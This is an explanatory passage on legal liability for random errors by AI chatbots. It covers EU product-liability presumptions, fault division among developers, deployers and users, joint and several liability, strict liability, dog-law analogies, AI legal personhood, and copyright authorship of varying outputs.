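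An English court faced a similar choice in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Between 1% and 3% of donated blood carried hepatitis C, and for part of the period in question doctors knew of the risk but could not identify the infected bags. The judge held that the infected bags were defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood, even though nobody could have avoided the risk. Later English judges have disagreed with parts of this reasoning. An infected bag differs physically from a clean one, so the case does not settle how to treat a model that gives one bad answer.

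The directive makes some of these things easier to prove. Once a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product caused harm through an obvious malfunction, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. A few successful replays should not be enough to do so, since a system with a high error rate can still give ten good answers in a row.

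These rules work less well if the company kept no record of the conversation, because it has to disclose only evidence it has. A company that deletes its logs might therefore be better off than one that keeps them and refuses to hand them over. The logging duties in the AI Act reduce the incentive to delete logs, but only for the systems they cover.

A company can also escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has dropped this defence. The defence should rarely help with random errors, since ordinary testing can reveal how often they occur.

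The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output, which would have helped patients who can't prove that a precaution would have changed the answer they received. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Victims who sue for negligence in the EU therefore still depend on each country's rules of proof.

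### Dividing the loss between developer, deployer and user

Several parties may have contributed to a random error. A developer trains the model, and a hospital that deploys it may choose the temperature and decide whether to check the answers. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado law that divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to how much each was at fault. The rule applies to discrimination claims about important decisions that an automated system materially influenced.

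Suppose an employer uses an AI system to score job applicants, and the scores vary from run to run. If the developer had warned the employer about this and recommended averaging several runs, but the employer rejected people after one, the employer would probably bear most of the fault. If the developer had known about the variation and concealed it, the developer would bear more of the fault. The law would not help the patient in the emergency case, whose claim is about an injury, not discrimination.

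Nguyen and colleagues propose a different rule for injuries, under which companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care would be jointly and severally liable. A victim could then collect the full compensation from any one of them. They propose this because mock jurors who could not assign fault to the AI often shifted some of it to the victim or the user, who may have no money.

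The table applies this rule to two of the divisions of fault in the leaked manuscript example. It assumes a loss of $100,000, a user who cannot pay, and a state that reduces compensation by the victim's own share of the fault.

| Fault of victim, company and user | Victim receives if each party pays only its own share | Victim receives under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 55% and 35% (company takes the AI's share) | $55,000 | $90,000 |
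| 25%, 30% and 45% (fault moves to victim and user) | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The rule protects the victim when jurors shift fault to a user who can't pay, but not when they shift it to the victim, who still loses $15,000 in this example. In states where any fault by the victim bars the claim, the victim would get nothing in either case unless the law also changed that bar.

Companies could object that a defendant with a small share of the fault might have to pay almost everything. The proposal limits this unfairness by applying only to those who failed to take reasonable care, so it does not help a patient harmed by one of the rare errors that remain after every reasonable precaution. Juries might also try to protect a company by finding it not at fault, but Nguyen and colleagues think this risk is small because few of their participants changed their verdicts in response to such rules.

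### Proposals for AI without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, proposed a more general approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). They think courts should stop looking for an AI's intentions and apply objective standards to the people and companies that design and use it, and that a company should not have a lower duty of care because it has replaced a human with an AI. A judge in the emergency case would then ask what a reasonable adviser would have told the patient and what a reasonable company would have done to reduce the risk. The result would not depend on whether chatbots have intentions, which Keshet and List disagree about.

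One objection is that some rules require intent or knowledge for good reasons. The actual malice rule protects people who make honest mistakes when criticising public figures, and an objective standard would weaken that protection. It is also unclear whether to apply the standard to each answer or to the system as a whole. A nurse who sends home one emergency patient in 1,000 may be careful overall and still be negligent towards that patient. If courts judged every chatbot answer as they judge a nurse's decision, a company could have to pay damages even after taking every reasonable precaution.

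An employer generally has to pay when an employee negligently injures someone at work, even if the employer chose and supervised the employee well. If the same rule applied to chatbots, a hospital would have to pay whenever its chatbot gave advice that would have been negligent coming from a nurse. But the employer's liability depends on the employee's own fault, so a court would have to treat the chatbot as if it had been at fault. It would also have to decide whether the hospital or the developer was the employer.

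In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ruled against Air Canada after the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate.

Full strict liability would avoid these questions by making the company pay for every injury its AI caused. A large company can predict its total number of errors fairly well, so it could insure against them or include the cost in its price, while a single patient can do neither. The main objection is that the company would pay for the patients its chatbot harms but earn little from those it saves. The company might therefore withdraw a service that does more good than harm, or make the chatbot tell almost everyone to go to hospital.

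Others would vary the rule with the type of system. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper use a system's transparency, supervision and predictability to choose between fault liability, strict liability and prohibition, according to the abstract of their paper in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). Predictability would have to mean more than determinism, since System B is deterministic but may fail a group of patients it was never tested on.

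In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Farrar (2026) describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers, modelled on medieval English dog law, to classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. New York City's business chatbot, which told employers that they could take a share of workers' tips, would count as a small pet whose owner pays for the occasional mistake. An AI that helps prioritise emergency patients would be more like a pit bull, which needs stricter rules. The researchers would class dangerous autonomous systems with no accountable owner as wolves.

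Nobody at City Hall programmed the chatbot's false answers, but on this view that does not excuse the city, just as a dog's owner can be liable for a bite without having ordered it. English and American courts traditionally held owners strictly liable for a bite if they already knew the dog was dangerous. A company is in a similar position if it has seen its chatbot fail in tests or has received a complaint like Starbuck's.

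Lawmakers could also make some AI-run organisations legal persons. Claims Journal reports that Delaware officials announced a plan in July 2026 for a new type of company that would give corporate personhood to firms run autonomously. A victim could then sue the firm itself. Suing would achieve little if the firm had no money, and its creators might set it up partly to protect their own money from such claims.

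### Varying outputs in copyright law

The US Copyright Office concluded in a 2025 report that people who only write prompts for current AI systems do not control the output enough to be its authors, partly because identical prompts can produce different outputs. The Office did not treat unpredictability as decisive, though. Jackson Pollock could not predict exactly where his paint would land, but he controlled the work enough to be its author because he chose the colours and layers and moved his own arm. A patient who asks a chatbot a question also has little control over the answer, which is a reason not to hold him responsible for it. The company offering the chatbot cannot use the same argument to escape liability, because it can change how often bad answers occur, even if it has no more control than the patient over a particular answer.
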